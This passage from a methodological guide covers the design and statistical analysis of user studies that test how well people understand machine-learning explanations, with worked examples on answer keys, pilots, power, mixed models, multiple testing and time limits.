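| Map of predictions for two features | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Smallest change that reverses the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the study's regression results. Three of the four are below the 33% that people would get by guessing, so participants found a wrong answer convincing rather than simply being unsure. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was right for four of them and random clicking would have produced 2.7. Xuan and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that people were not using the option to avoid effort. That seems right, but the figure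 also shows that people were reluctant to conclude that the information was missing.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw a true version of each answerable statement and the rest saw a false one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. This check is useful because some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

A researcher who marks "cannot be inferred" as the correct answer should prove it by finding two models that fit everything on the screen but for which the question has different answers. Suppose participants are asked whether having B can raise someone's risk, and they see only a chart of how many of the eight predictions would reverse if each feature changed: six for A, two for B and two for C. In the example model, having B can raise the risk. But if the second rule were "else if *not* B and C, high", having B could only lower it, and the chart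 would look the same. The answer therefore cannot be inferred from the chart, but it is easy to find in the rule list, so a study that compares the two needs a separate answer key for each.

One of the 2024 study's statements would not pass this test. Participants who saw the complete decision tree had to judge whether blood pressure had "the most impact" on one person's prediction, and the answer marked correct was "cannot infer". But an expert could work out the effect of every change from the full tree, and whether blood pressure had the most impact would depend on how they defined the term. The researcher should either define "most impact" or hide part of the model.

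*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested whether people can learn to recognise what an explanation leaves out. The 316 participants each saw a credit model's scores explained by either a feature attribution or a set of curves showing how one applicant's score would change if a single feature changed.

Each participant answered the same five kinds of question about two applicants, and whether a question could be answered depended on the explanation. Only the attribution showed which features had the biggest impact on the score, and only the curves showed whether a higher value of a feature would raise it. For both groups, the correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

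Before the test, some participants practised with a chatbot that told them when a question couldn't be answered from the explanation. For others, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that did answer the question. Nobody had the chatbot during the test.

| Practice before the test | "Cannot tell" questions correct, attribution | "Cannot tell" questions correct, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
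| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People improved on the four questions that did have answers, from 67.6% to 80.4% with the attribution and by about 13 points with the curves. If the chatbot had only taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on these questions. We can check this only because Xuan and colleagues reported the two kinds of question separately. Someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60% overall. A better balance is to make "cannot tell" the right answer about as often as each of the other options.

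"Cannot be inferred" and "I don't know" should also be separate answer options. Otherwise, a confused participant who wants to move on gets the same credit as one who has worked out that the information is missing.

### Piloting questions and dropping bad ones

A pilot can reveal faults that researchers miss because they know the model too well. In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tried out their tasks in 2014 with 18 students and teaching assistants. Only 62.5% of answers to the "discover" questions were correct. Some people rated these questions as easy but got almost all of them wrong, which suggested that they had misunderstood the task. Piltaver and colleagues made the instructions clearer. They also required everyone to answer a practice question correctly before each task, because early testers had been much slower on the first question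 than on later ones.

For the 2024 study, Xuan and colleagues ran two pilot rounds with 12 researchers and two more with 15 people from the panel they planned to recruit from. Colleagues are good at spotting a second right answer, but people like the eventual participants are more likely to show which words are confusing. A practical procedure is:

1. Generate the key by computer and check every option against it.
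2. Have two colleagues answer the questions independently, without seeing the key. Investigate every disagreement.
3. Have about ten people answer without the interpretation, to find questions that prior knowledge can answer.
4. Watch three to five people from the target group use each format while they say what they are thinking. Ask them to explain their right answers too, because some will be right for the wrong reason.
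5. Run the full study with 15 to 20 people and look at which wrong options they choose.

This last pilot is too small to measure difficulty precisely. If half of all practitioners could answer a question, the share of 15 participants who get it right could easily be anywhere from 25% to 75%. But the pilot can reveal a wrong option that nobody chooses, or a question that the best participants get wrong and the weakest get right. The second pattern often means that the answer key is wrong or that careful readers have found another defensible answer.

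The researcher should decide before the main study what counts as a reason to drop a question:

- It has more than one defensible answer, or none.
- People can answer it about as well without the interpretation.
- It depends on a term that only one condition uses.
- Nearly everyone gets it right with every format, and the study doesn't need it as a check that people understood the instructions.

Difficulty is not a reason to drop a question, and neither is the fact that it favours a particular format. Suppose a tree and a list are equally good overall, but the tree's lead on ten questions is, by chance, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, 0, −2, −4, −6 and −8 points, which averages zero. If the researcher drops the last two questions as "confusing", the tree's average lead becomes 1.75 points.

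When a question is faulty in one format, the researcher should drop both it and its counterpart in the other format, so that the two sets still match. If no one notices the fault until after the main study, someone who has not seen the results by condition should decide whether to drop the question. The report should give the results both with and without it.

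## Testing differences in accuracy and choosing the sample size

Scoring turns a study into a table of right and wrong answers. A significance test then gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were really no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The choice of test depends on how many questions each person answers, and on whether the conclusion should hold for new questions as well as new people:

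| Test | Data | The result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test | One answer per person | New people, same question |
| McNemar's test | One answer per person in each of two conditions | New people, same question |
| Paired t-test | One average score per person in each of two conditions | New people, same questions |
| Mixed-effects logistic regression | Every answer, labelled by person and question | New people and new questions of the same kind |

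### One question against guessing

The binomial test shows whether people do better than guessing. If n people each answer a question once and the guessing rate is g, the probability that at least x of them are right by luck is:

P(X ≥ x) = sum of C(n, k) × g^k × (1 − g)^(n − k) for k = x, x + 1, ..., n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If 15 of 20 practitioners correctly answer a question with two options, the probability of at least that many correct answers from guessing is 0.021. A two-sided test, which also counts results equally far below the number expected from guessing, gives p = 0.041. The test assumes that the answers are independent, which is reasonable if each comes from a different person who worked alone.

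A small p-value shows only that some participants weren't just guessing. On a two-choice question, a group of 20 would average 15 correct answers even if only half knew the answer and the rest guessed.

### One question under two conditions

McNemar's test compares two conditions when each person answers one question in each. People who get both right or both wrong don't help to show which condition is better. The test therefore uses only b, the number who are right only with the tree, and c, the number who are right only with the rule list:

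z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the formats are equally easy, each of these people is as likely to be in one group as the other, and z will fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

In Bastani and colleagues' study, the question about arthritis medication had the largest gap. About 42 of the 46 students were right with the tree and 30 with the list, so b − c is 12. Only four students were wrong with the tree, so c is at most 4. Depending on how the answers pair up, p is between 0.0002 and 0.007. Even the larger value stays below 0.05 when multiplied by five to correct for choosing the largest of five gaps. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although differences in the wrong options could still explain part of it.

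Those p-values come from the "mid-p" version of the test, which suits small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. At the 5% significance level, the traditional exact version was too conservative, and its false-positive rate never reached 4%. The mid-p version's rate came closer to 5% without exceeding it. The mid-p value is the two-sided exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. With b = 16 and c = 4, this lowers p from 0.012 to 0.007.

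A single question gives little information per person. If 20% of people answer correctly only with the tree and 10% only with the list, a study needs about 233 people for an 80% chance of a significant result. Asking several questions and averaging each person's scores reduces that number considerably.

### Each person's average score

A paired t-test starts with each person's score in one condition minus their score in the other. If D is the average of these differences, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of people, then:

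t = D / (s / √n)

The test assumes that the differences are independent across people and that their average is roughly normally distributed. The second assumption is safe with 46 people, even if a score out of five can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

With very few people, a sign-flip test is a good check. If the formats are equally easy, each person's difference in accuracy is as likely to favour one as the other. The researcher therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero, in either direction, as the observed average. If all eight people in a study do better with the tree by the same amount, only two of the 256 possible sets of signs give an average that extreme, so p = 0.008. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) used sign-flip tests alongside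 paired t-tests.

A published p-value often reveals more than it seems to. Bastani and colleagues reported p = 0.02 from 46 people, which implies a t of about 2.41. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, gives a formula for turning this into a standardised difference, the average difference divided by its standard deviation:

d = t / √n = 2.41 / √46 ≈ 0.36

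The 95% confidence interval runs from about a sixth of the observed difference to nearly twice that difference. If the observed difference was 10 points, the interval would be roughly 2 to 18 points. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the tree was easier but little information about how much easier.

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant difference if one of a given size exists. If the true difference equals the observed one, a repeat with 46 people would have a power of about 65%, and reaching 80% would take about 64 people. If the true difference is half as large, reaching 80% would take about 250 people. The smaller difference is plausible because significant results from small studies tend to be overestimates. Brysbaert points out that with 20 people, only a standardised difference above 0.47 is significant, so a literature that publishes only significant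 results will contain no smaller differences from studies of that size.

### Why one person's answers are not independent

Answers from the same person are not independent. Someone who misunderstands "else", for example, will get several questions wrong for the same reason. If 20 people each answer ten questions, a test that counts 200 independent answers instead of 20 people will seem much more powerful than it is.

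If each person gives m answers and the correlation between one person's answers is r, then N answers are worth only:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. If a researcher compares two separate groups of this kind and ignores the correlation, about 31% of comparisons with no true difference will be significant, instead of the intended 5%.

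In a within-participants design, differences in ability cancel out, so an analysis that ignores who gave each answer can understate the evidence for a difference between formats. But people can also differ in how much a format helps them, and many answers from a few people give little information about that variation. In the study for *eTracer* (2026), 30 people made 35 decisions each. The 1,050 decisions give a lot of information about those 30 people, but a claim about people in general still rests on a sample of 30.

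Averaging each person's answers, as a paired t-test does, solves this problem. It leaves another, because the questions are also a sample.

### Modelling people and questions together

A mixed-effects logistic regression uses every answer and allows for differences between people and between questions. If p is the probability that a particular person answers a particular question correctly, the simplest version is:

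log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × format + person + question

The left-hand side is the log odds of a correct answer. "Format" is 1 for the tree and 0 for the list, so b is the effect of using the tree instead of the list. "Person" is positive for people who do better than average, and "question" is positive for easy questions. The software models these two terms as normally distributed and estimates how widely each varies.

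Suppose a is 0.85 and b is 0.54. A typical person on a typical question is right 70% of the time with the list and 80% with the tree. For someone whose "person" term is 1, the tree raises accuracy from 86% to 92%. The effect is the same on the log-odds scale, but the second person has less room to improve.

*Mirror symmetry and aging* notes that an ordinary analysis of variance on percentages can produce impossible confidence intervals, such as 65% to 115%. This is one reason to avoid that analysis.

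The model also needs to allow the effect of the format to vary:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + (b + person's effect + question's effect) × format + person + question

The two new terms are called random slopes. Leaving them out will produce too many false positives if the tree helps some people or questions much more than others. But *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* explains that including every possible term can reduce power if the effect barely varies. A small data set also may not contain enough information to estimate all the terms, in which case the software fails to find a stable answer. Researchers should include both slopes for the main comparison and decide in advance how to simplify the model if it fails, for instance by dropping the correlations between random terms before any slope.

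Accounting for the kind of question can change a study's conclusion. In *Flexibility in data interpretation*, people did three tasks using the same data in different formats. A mixed logistic model found no significant overall effect of format (p = 0.056), but the effect clearly depended on the task (p < 0.001). If a tree is better for counterfactual questions and a rule list is better for questions about further facts, an overall average would hide both differences.

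### Why more people cannot replace more questions

A t-test on people's average scores treats the questions as fixed, so its result applies only to those questions. That is fine if the questions cover everything the researcher cares about, such as the six checks that a company's auditors perform. But most studies claim that one format is easier to understand in general, and any five questions are a small sample of those someone could ask.

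Suppose each person answers q pairs of matched questions, one of each pair with the tree and one with the list. The chance error in the estimated difference has three parts:

standard error = √(P² / n + Q² / q + E² / (n × q))

P is how much the tree's advantage varies between people, Q is how much it varies between questions, and E is the remaining noise in each pair of answers. More people reduce the parts with P and E but have no effect on the part with Q. With plausible values of 10, 15 and 57 percentage points, the standard errors are:

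| People | 5 question pairs | 20 question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 7.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 6.8 points | 3.4 points |

Twenty people who answer 20 pairs give a more precise estimate than 1,000 people who answer five pairs. With only five pairs, no number of people would be enough to establish that a true advantage of 10 points holds for questions in general.

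Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, describe the same limit in psychology. If an experiment has too few items, the number of people it needs rises rapidly, and no number may be enough. With only five questions, a mixed model also can't reliably estimate how much questions vary, so it is more honest to report each question's result and limit the claim to those questions.

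In some studies, each sampled item is an explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automated scores of explanations with people's ratings of them. Each data set had only 25 or 30 explanations, so the study had 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.5. Recruiting more people to rate the same explanations would have made each explanation's average rating more precise without increasing the number of explanations.

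*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) says that researchers seldom account for the sampling of materials, despite numerous warnings. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new, comparable materials as well as new people, and often more of them. If a study comparing trees and lists were repeated with the same questions, it could reproduce a result caused by a quirk of those questions.

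### Choosing the number of people

The researcher should start with the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If a company would switch formats for an improvement of 10 points but not for 3, the study should have good power for 10. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate numbers are:

- Between participants: people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²
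- Within participants: people in total = 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (standard deviation / difference)²

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. To detect a difference of 10 points when the standard deviation is 20, a between-participants design needs about 63 people per group, or 126 in all. With ρ = 0.5, a within-participants design needs about 32 people. Exact calculations for a t-test add one or two people to each figure.

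The standard deviation of scores depends partly on the number of questions. If people average 75% and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, their scores on ten questions per format will have a standard deviation of about 20 points and a correlation between formats of a little above 0.5. With only five questions per format, the scores are noisier and less correlated, so the within-participants design needs just over 50 people.

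Standardised differences can be misleading for the same reason. Brysbaert and Stevens analysed an experiment in which related prompts helped people recognise words 16 milliseconds faster. The standardised difference, calculated from each person's average, was 0.19 with 20 words and 0.87 with 420, although the effect in milliseconds was about the same. A published standardised difference is therefore a poor guide for a study with a different number of questions, and it is better to plan in percentage points.

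Researchers can also get the wrong sample size from software by entering the wrong version of d. Brysbaert distinguishes two versions for within-participants studies. One divides the average difference between conditions by the standard deviation of people's scores, and the other divides it by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's scores in the two conditions. The second version already reflects the correlation between conditions. If a researcher enters a d of 0.4 calculated the second way and also enters a correlation of 0.95, the software accounts for the correlation twice and gives a sample size of 8 instead of 52.

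A pilot won't reliably estimate the difference either. Brysbaert shows this with published comparisons of older and younger adults' vocabularies, where the standardised differences in studies with about 20 people ranged from roughly −1.5 to 2.5. Estimates of the standard deviation can also be wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but it was 23.7 in one group. Researchers should therefore also calculate the sample size for a pessimistically large standard deviation.

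Adding a third format requires many more participants if the study has to establish the whole ranking. Suppose the best and worst formats differ by 0.4 standard deviations and each person sees one format. Comparing those two takes 100 people per format. Adding a third halfway between them raises this to 580 per format, according to Brysbaert, because the study must detect two gaps half as large. Standard software gives only 82 per format because it calculates the chance of finding some difference among the three, not the chance of ranking them correctly.

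Current studies are often much smaller. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies, which had an average of 34.5 users each. This average includes interview studies, which can be useful with only a few participants. But 21 of the quantitative studies (51%) had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those reported sample size as a limitation.

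With a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5, a within-participants study with 34 people can detect a difference of 10 points. With 16 people, it can detect a difference of about 15 points. If the 34 people are instead split into two groups of 17, the smallest difference the study can detect is about 20 points. Studies this small can miss differences that would matter to users, though small samples are understandable when the participants are doctors.

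### Simulating a study before running it

The formulas above do not allow for variation between questions, so they can give too small a sample size for a mixed model. Researchers often use them anyway. Xuan and colleagues used a calculation for an analysis of variance to set a target of 318 participants for their chatbot study, then analysed right and wrong answers with a mixed model. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used a chi-squared formula to choose 286 participants for a mixed-effects logistic regression. These samples may well have been large enough, but the calculations can't show that they were.

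Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend simulation instead. For a study of trees and rule lists, the procedure is:

1. Choose the accuracy with the list, the smallest improvement worth finding, and how much people, questions and the effect of the format vary.
2. Generate random values for, say, 40 people and 20 questions. If a person's term is 0.6 and a question's is −0.4, the log odds with the tree in the earlier example are 0.85 + 0.54 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.59, plus that person's and question's random slopes. Without the slopes, this is an 83% chance of being right.
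3. Draw each answer at random with the resulting probability. Delete about as many answers as people are likely to leave blank.
4. Fit the planned model and record whether the effect of the format is significant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.
6. Try other numbers of people and questions until the power is high enough.

With 1,000 repetitions, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points if the true power is 80%, as *A power analysis framework* notes.

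Kumle and colleagues illustrate this with a planned study of whether native and non-native English speakers can tell words from non-words. With 20 people and 100 words, the study would collect 2,000 answers but have only 16.7% power to detect the difference between the groups. Each group would have only ten people, and collecting more answers from the same people could not fully make up for that.

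The hardest part is justifying the assumptions in step 1. The best basis for them is data from an earlier study with similar questions. Without such data, the researcher should try several plausible values and choose a sample large enough for the less favourable ones. Kumle and colleagues also repeat their simulations with all effects 15% smaller, in case the assumed effects are too large.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should also run the simulation with no effect to check the planned analysis. About 5% of the results should be significant at the 0.05 level. If 15% are, the analysis is unsound because it produces too many false positives.

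### A study with 1,000 people

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, reported in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, paid each $3.50 and showed them three models in random order: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The logistic regression multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and converted the total to a probability. Participants filled in the steps of this calculation on a form, and they used a similar but much longer form for the neural network.

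The researchers trained the models on four artificial data sets so that participants could not use prior knowledge. For each model, a participant worked out the output for one input and then judged what the output would be after a small change to that input. In the second task, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Half the correct answers in each task were "yes", and the output changed in half the cases, so guessing or always repeating the first answer would score at most 50% on average.

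Slack and colleagues kept the data from 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said that they had tried to answer correctly:

| Model | First output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

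The tree's lead over both other models is far too large to be due to chance. Slack and colleagues also conclude that logistic regression is "locally interpretable", because people did significantly better than guessing on both tasks. That is a low standard, because with 930 people a result can be highly significant even when most participants could not do the task. Assuming each person either knew the answer or guessed, only about 27% knew the logistic regression's first output.

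Slack and colleagues considered 28 tests and multiplied every p-value by 28. This correction determined whether two of the results were significant. When participants answered questions about the neural network on the changed input, their 499 correct answers had a p-value of about 0.028 before the correction and 0.78 after it. The study therefore found no evidence that people could do this task. The confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 49% to 59%, so the study didn't show that they couldn't do it either.

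The other result was the logistic regression's lead of 36 people over the neural network on the first task. Its p-value was about 0.046 before the correction and 1.3 after it. A probability can't exceed 1, so researchers usually report such a value as 1.

Slack and colleagues compared the models with Fisher's exact test, which assumes that different people answered about each model. McNemar's test would have been better because the same 930 people used every model. For the lead of 36, it gives z = 36 / √(b + c), where b + c is the number of people who were right with only one of the two models. If people's answers about the two models were unrelated, b + c would be about 440 and z would be about 1.7, much as in the published test. For the lead to stay significant after the correction, b + c would have to be about 150 or lower. This seems unlikely, so the wrong test probably didn't change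 the conclusion.

A fault in the survey ended it early for anyone who received two of the eight inputs for one of the trees. Prolific replaced these people with others who received different inputs, so the results exclude those two inputs. If the excluded inputs were unusually hard, the tree's score is slightly too high. They were two of the 32 inputs for trees, so even if everyone had got both wrong, the tree's accuracy would have been about 72%, still well above the logistic regression's 64%.

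As in Bastani and colleagues' study, the number of models limits the conclusions more than the number of people does. Slack and colleagues used four trained models of each type, one per data set, and about 30 people answered questions about each input. Their study is strong evidence about those models in those formats, but not about larger trees or better formats for logistic regression.

### Preregistration and multiple tests

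If there is no true difference, one test has a 5% chance of a false positive. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%, and with 28 it is 76%. Slack and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction. They counted all 28 tests they had considered, although they reported only 15. This is right because the tests a researcher leaves out could also have produced false positives.

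Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. The researcher compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30, one result is significant under Bonferroni and three are under Holm.

Researchers disagree about when to correct for multiple comparisons. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* made no correction for its five planned comparisons, on the grounds that each addressed a separate question. This is defensible if the report gives every result and treats each one separately, but not if its main claim depends on whichever comparison happens to be significant. The simplest policy is to choose one main comparison in advance, which needs no correction, and use Holm's method for the rest.

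Preregistration makes that choice credible because the researcher publishes a dated plan before collecting data. *eTracer* named one of its four hypotheses as primary and set its sample size to detect a large difference on it, 0.8 standard deviations, after a Holm–Bonferroni correction. Slack and colleagues preregistered the predictions that people would take longer and be less accurate when a model needed more operations to produce its output. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations only for trees. They did not preregister a prediction about which type of model people would understand best, although that comparison attracts the most attention. This hardly matters here because the tree's lead is so large, but it would matter if the p-value were 0.03.

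A plan should specify the main comparison, the exact test, the number of people and questions, how blank answers will be treated, and when data collection will stop. A researcher who tests after every ten people, up to five times, and stops at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

### Skipped answers

Leaving out skipped answers can hide a real difference, because people skip more when a format is confusing. Suppose 46 people answer a question with each format:

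| | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Accuracy without skips | Accuracy with skips as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 40 | 4 | 2 | 91% | 87% |
| Rule list | 30 | 4 | 12 | 88% | 65% |

A mixed model can run with missing answers, but by default it drops them, which amounts to assuming that people who skipped a question would have done as well as similar people who answered similar questions. Someone who skips a question because they are confused would probably have done worse.

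It is usually best to count a skip as not correct in the main analysis, since the person failed to get an answer from the interpretation. The researcher should then check whether the conclusion changes if skips count as guesses. In a logistic regression, where every answer has to be right or wrong, this means replacing each skip with a random guess, repeating the analysis many times and combining the results. If one format does better under only one of these rules, the researcher should report that. It is reasonable to leave out skips caused by a technical fault.

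### Showing that two formats are about equally good

As with Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole questions, a non-significant difference does not show that two formats are equal. To claim that there is no meaningful difference, the researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and show that any loss is smaller than that. This is a non-inferiority test:

t = (D + margin) / standard error

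A noninferiority test checks whether a new format lowers scores by less than a chosen margin. D is the new format's mean score minus the old one's. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the new format passes if the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for D is above minus the margin. Suppose 32 people each use both formats and score 2 points lower on average with a rule list than with a tree, and the standard deviation of their differences is 20 points. The interval runs from −8 to 4, so the list passes with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5.

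Combining this test with an ordinary one gives four possible conclusions, a scheme that *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used with a margin of 10 points:

| | Loss as large as the margin ruled out | Loss as large as the margin not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Significant loss | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| No significant loss | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

The label "meaningful reduction" is too strong for some of the results it covers. For example, it would apply to a significant loss of 6 points with an interval from 1 to 11, although the true loss could easily be too small to matter. Reporting the interval next to the label is clearer.

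The margin should come from the practical purpose of the study, because almost any format will pass if the margin is wide enough. A narrower margin requires more people. If two formats are truly equal and the standard deviation of the differences is 20 points, a study needs about 25 people for 80% power with a margin of 10 points, and about 99 with a margin of 5. An equivalence test needs more people because it must rule out a meaningful difference in both directions. For a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, Brysbaert recommends 215 people in a within-participants design or two groups of 430.

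## Setting time limits and testing response times

Two formats often lead to equally accurate answers on easy questions, but people may still answer faster with one than with the other. Many studies therefore record time as well as accuracy. *ReShap* (2026), for example, measured both as 50 people predicted which move a decision tree would make in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. But the study tested only one interpretation, and an average time is hard to judge without another format to compare it with.

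### What a fast answer can mean

People may answer quickly because the interpretation was easy to use, because they clicked without thinking, or because they gave up, and they may answer slowly because they were confused, careful or interrupted.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants' first choices were about as accurate when made in under two seconds (65.4% correct) as when they took more than 20 seconds (64.6%). Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the fast participants were doing more than clicking at random. Before checking, the researchers had assumed, as others often do, that very fast answers are careless.

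Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used a hidden timer to measure how long 100 people took to identify which of four goals a game-playing program was pursuing. For three of the four kinds of explanation, right and wrong answers took similar amounts of time. For the fourth, right answers took longer (p = 0.029), but this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for four tests. People who took longer overall were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.325). Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, and it explains only about 11% of the variation in accuracy, but with 100 people it is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.001).

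### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

People can often be more accurate if they take longer. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes this pattern in animals from insects to primates. People partly choose how long to take, and whether participants in a two-choice experiment will favour speed or accuracy is largely unpredictable, according to *Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed information test*.

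The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of simple decisions, shows why this matters. A person collects evidence for "yes" or "no" and answers once the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. Cautious people set a higher threshold. In the simplest version, the average time to decide is:

time = k × (2p − 1) × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is accuracy, log is the natural logarithm, and k is larger for formats that are harder to use. If k is 17 seconds, the possible results are:

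| Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|
| 70% | 6 seconds |
| 80% | 14 seconds |
| 90% | 30 seconds |
| 95% | 45 seconds |
| 99% | 77 seconds |

Suppose a tree and a rule list both have this k, so they are equally easy, but people hurry with the tree because it looks simple and take more care with the list. They get 80% right in 14 seconds with the tree and 90% right in 30 seconds with the list. These results differ only because people chose to work at different speeds, but a researcher who looks only at time will conclude that the tree is twice as easy, and one who looks only at accuracy will prefer the list.

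Dividing time by accuracy to get a single "efficiency" score does not solve the problem. The scores here would be about 18 seconds for the tree and 33 for the list. Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* that the inventors of this score advised against using it when people might be trading accuracy for speed.

Stafford and colleagues also simulated studies of two groups with the same ability but different levels of caution. With large samples, almost every comparison of response times showed a significant difference in favour of the less cautious group. Fitting a drift-diffusion model to both time and accuracy avoided these false positives. When the groups were equally cautious, the model also needed fewer people to detect a true difference in ability, about 55 per group compared with 115 for accuracy alone and 140 for time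 alone.

These simulations assumed 40 decisions per person, each taking about one second, and used the same kind of model to generate and analyse the data. The gains may not carry over to questions that take a minute of step-by-step reasoning. For those, it is safer to report time and accuracy separately and to give everyone the same instructions and incentives. Incentives can matter a lot: in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision.

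### Choosing a time limit

| Limit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy reflects what people can work out | People can make up for a harder format by taking longer, and a few times will be very long |
| Suggested, with an option to skip | Sessions are easier to schedule | Some people ignore the limit and others rush |
| Enforced | Everyone has the same maximum time | People guess when time is running out |

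In pilot studies for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that accuracy was much lower when they asked people to respond quickly or within a time limit. People preferred to answer as time ran out rather than risk leaving a question blank. The paper gives no figures for the pilots, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from these last-second answers and how much from people hurrying throughout.

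When people guess because time is running out, a difference in speed can turn into a difference in accuracy. Suppose that, with unlimited time, people would get 90% right with either format, but 10% of answers with the tree and 40% with the list would take more than a minute. With a one-minute limit, if people who run out of time guess between two options, accuracy falls to 86% with the tree and 74% with the list. Someone who saw only these scores might think that people often misread the list, when they actually needed more time.

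A suggested time limit can also have a large effect. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by reading decision sets. Some participants saw one timer for the whole session and another that counted down a "recommended" 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned red at zero, but they could keep working.

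Among participants with no AI help, those without timers scored 0.66 on average and took an average of 86 seconds per question, while those with timers scored 0.51 and took 44 seconds. Each group had only about 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The timers also changed how other conditions compared. Some participants saw an AI recommendation before answering, while others saw it only after giving a first answer. These groups took 76 and 79 seconds per question, respectively, without timers, and 41 and 55 seconds with them. A researcher who uses timers could therefore find a difference in speed between two formats that a researcher who doesn't use them would not find.

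In another experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had the same people alternate between blocks with and without timers. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed. A study that compares different time limits should therefore give each participant only one.

For most studies, it is best not to enforce a time limit and to tell people to put accuracy first and speed second. Asking people to skip a question after a couple of minutes, as Bastani and colleagues did, is reasonable if a pilot shows that few people need longer, even with the slower format. It is best not to show a countdown. An enforced limit makes sense when the real task has a deadline, but the result then applies only to work under a similar deadline.

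### What slows readers down

In their main experiments, Narayanan and colleagues told people to put accuracy first and speed second. They recruited 600 people on MTurk, and 452 met the inclusion criteria. Each question showed a recommendation, some facts about an alien, and a decision set that described the alien's food preferences or medical treatment. Participants had to say whether the recommendation was consistent with the decision set's rules.

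Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) extended this work in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people and included 367 in the analysis. Participants also predicted recommendations themselves (forward simulation) and answered counterfactual questions.

Both teams varied the length of the decision sets, how often terms appeared, and how many new concepts people had to learn. For example, one decision set defined "windy" as "coughing or checking the news" and used the new word in a later rule. In other versions, the rules repeated the full definition instead of giving it a name. The next table shows the estimated effects on response time in seconds, with a range that covers the food and medicine versions:

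| Change to the decision set | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 slower | 1.0 to 1.2 slower |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 to 1.7 slower | 1.6 to 2.4 slower |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 slower | 5.9 to 6.0 slower |
| Definitions repeated in full instead of named | 11.8 to 15.3 faster | 7.9 to 13.0 faster |
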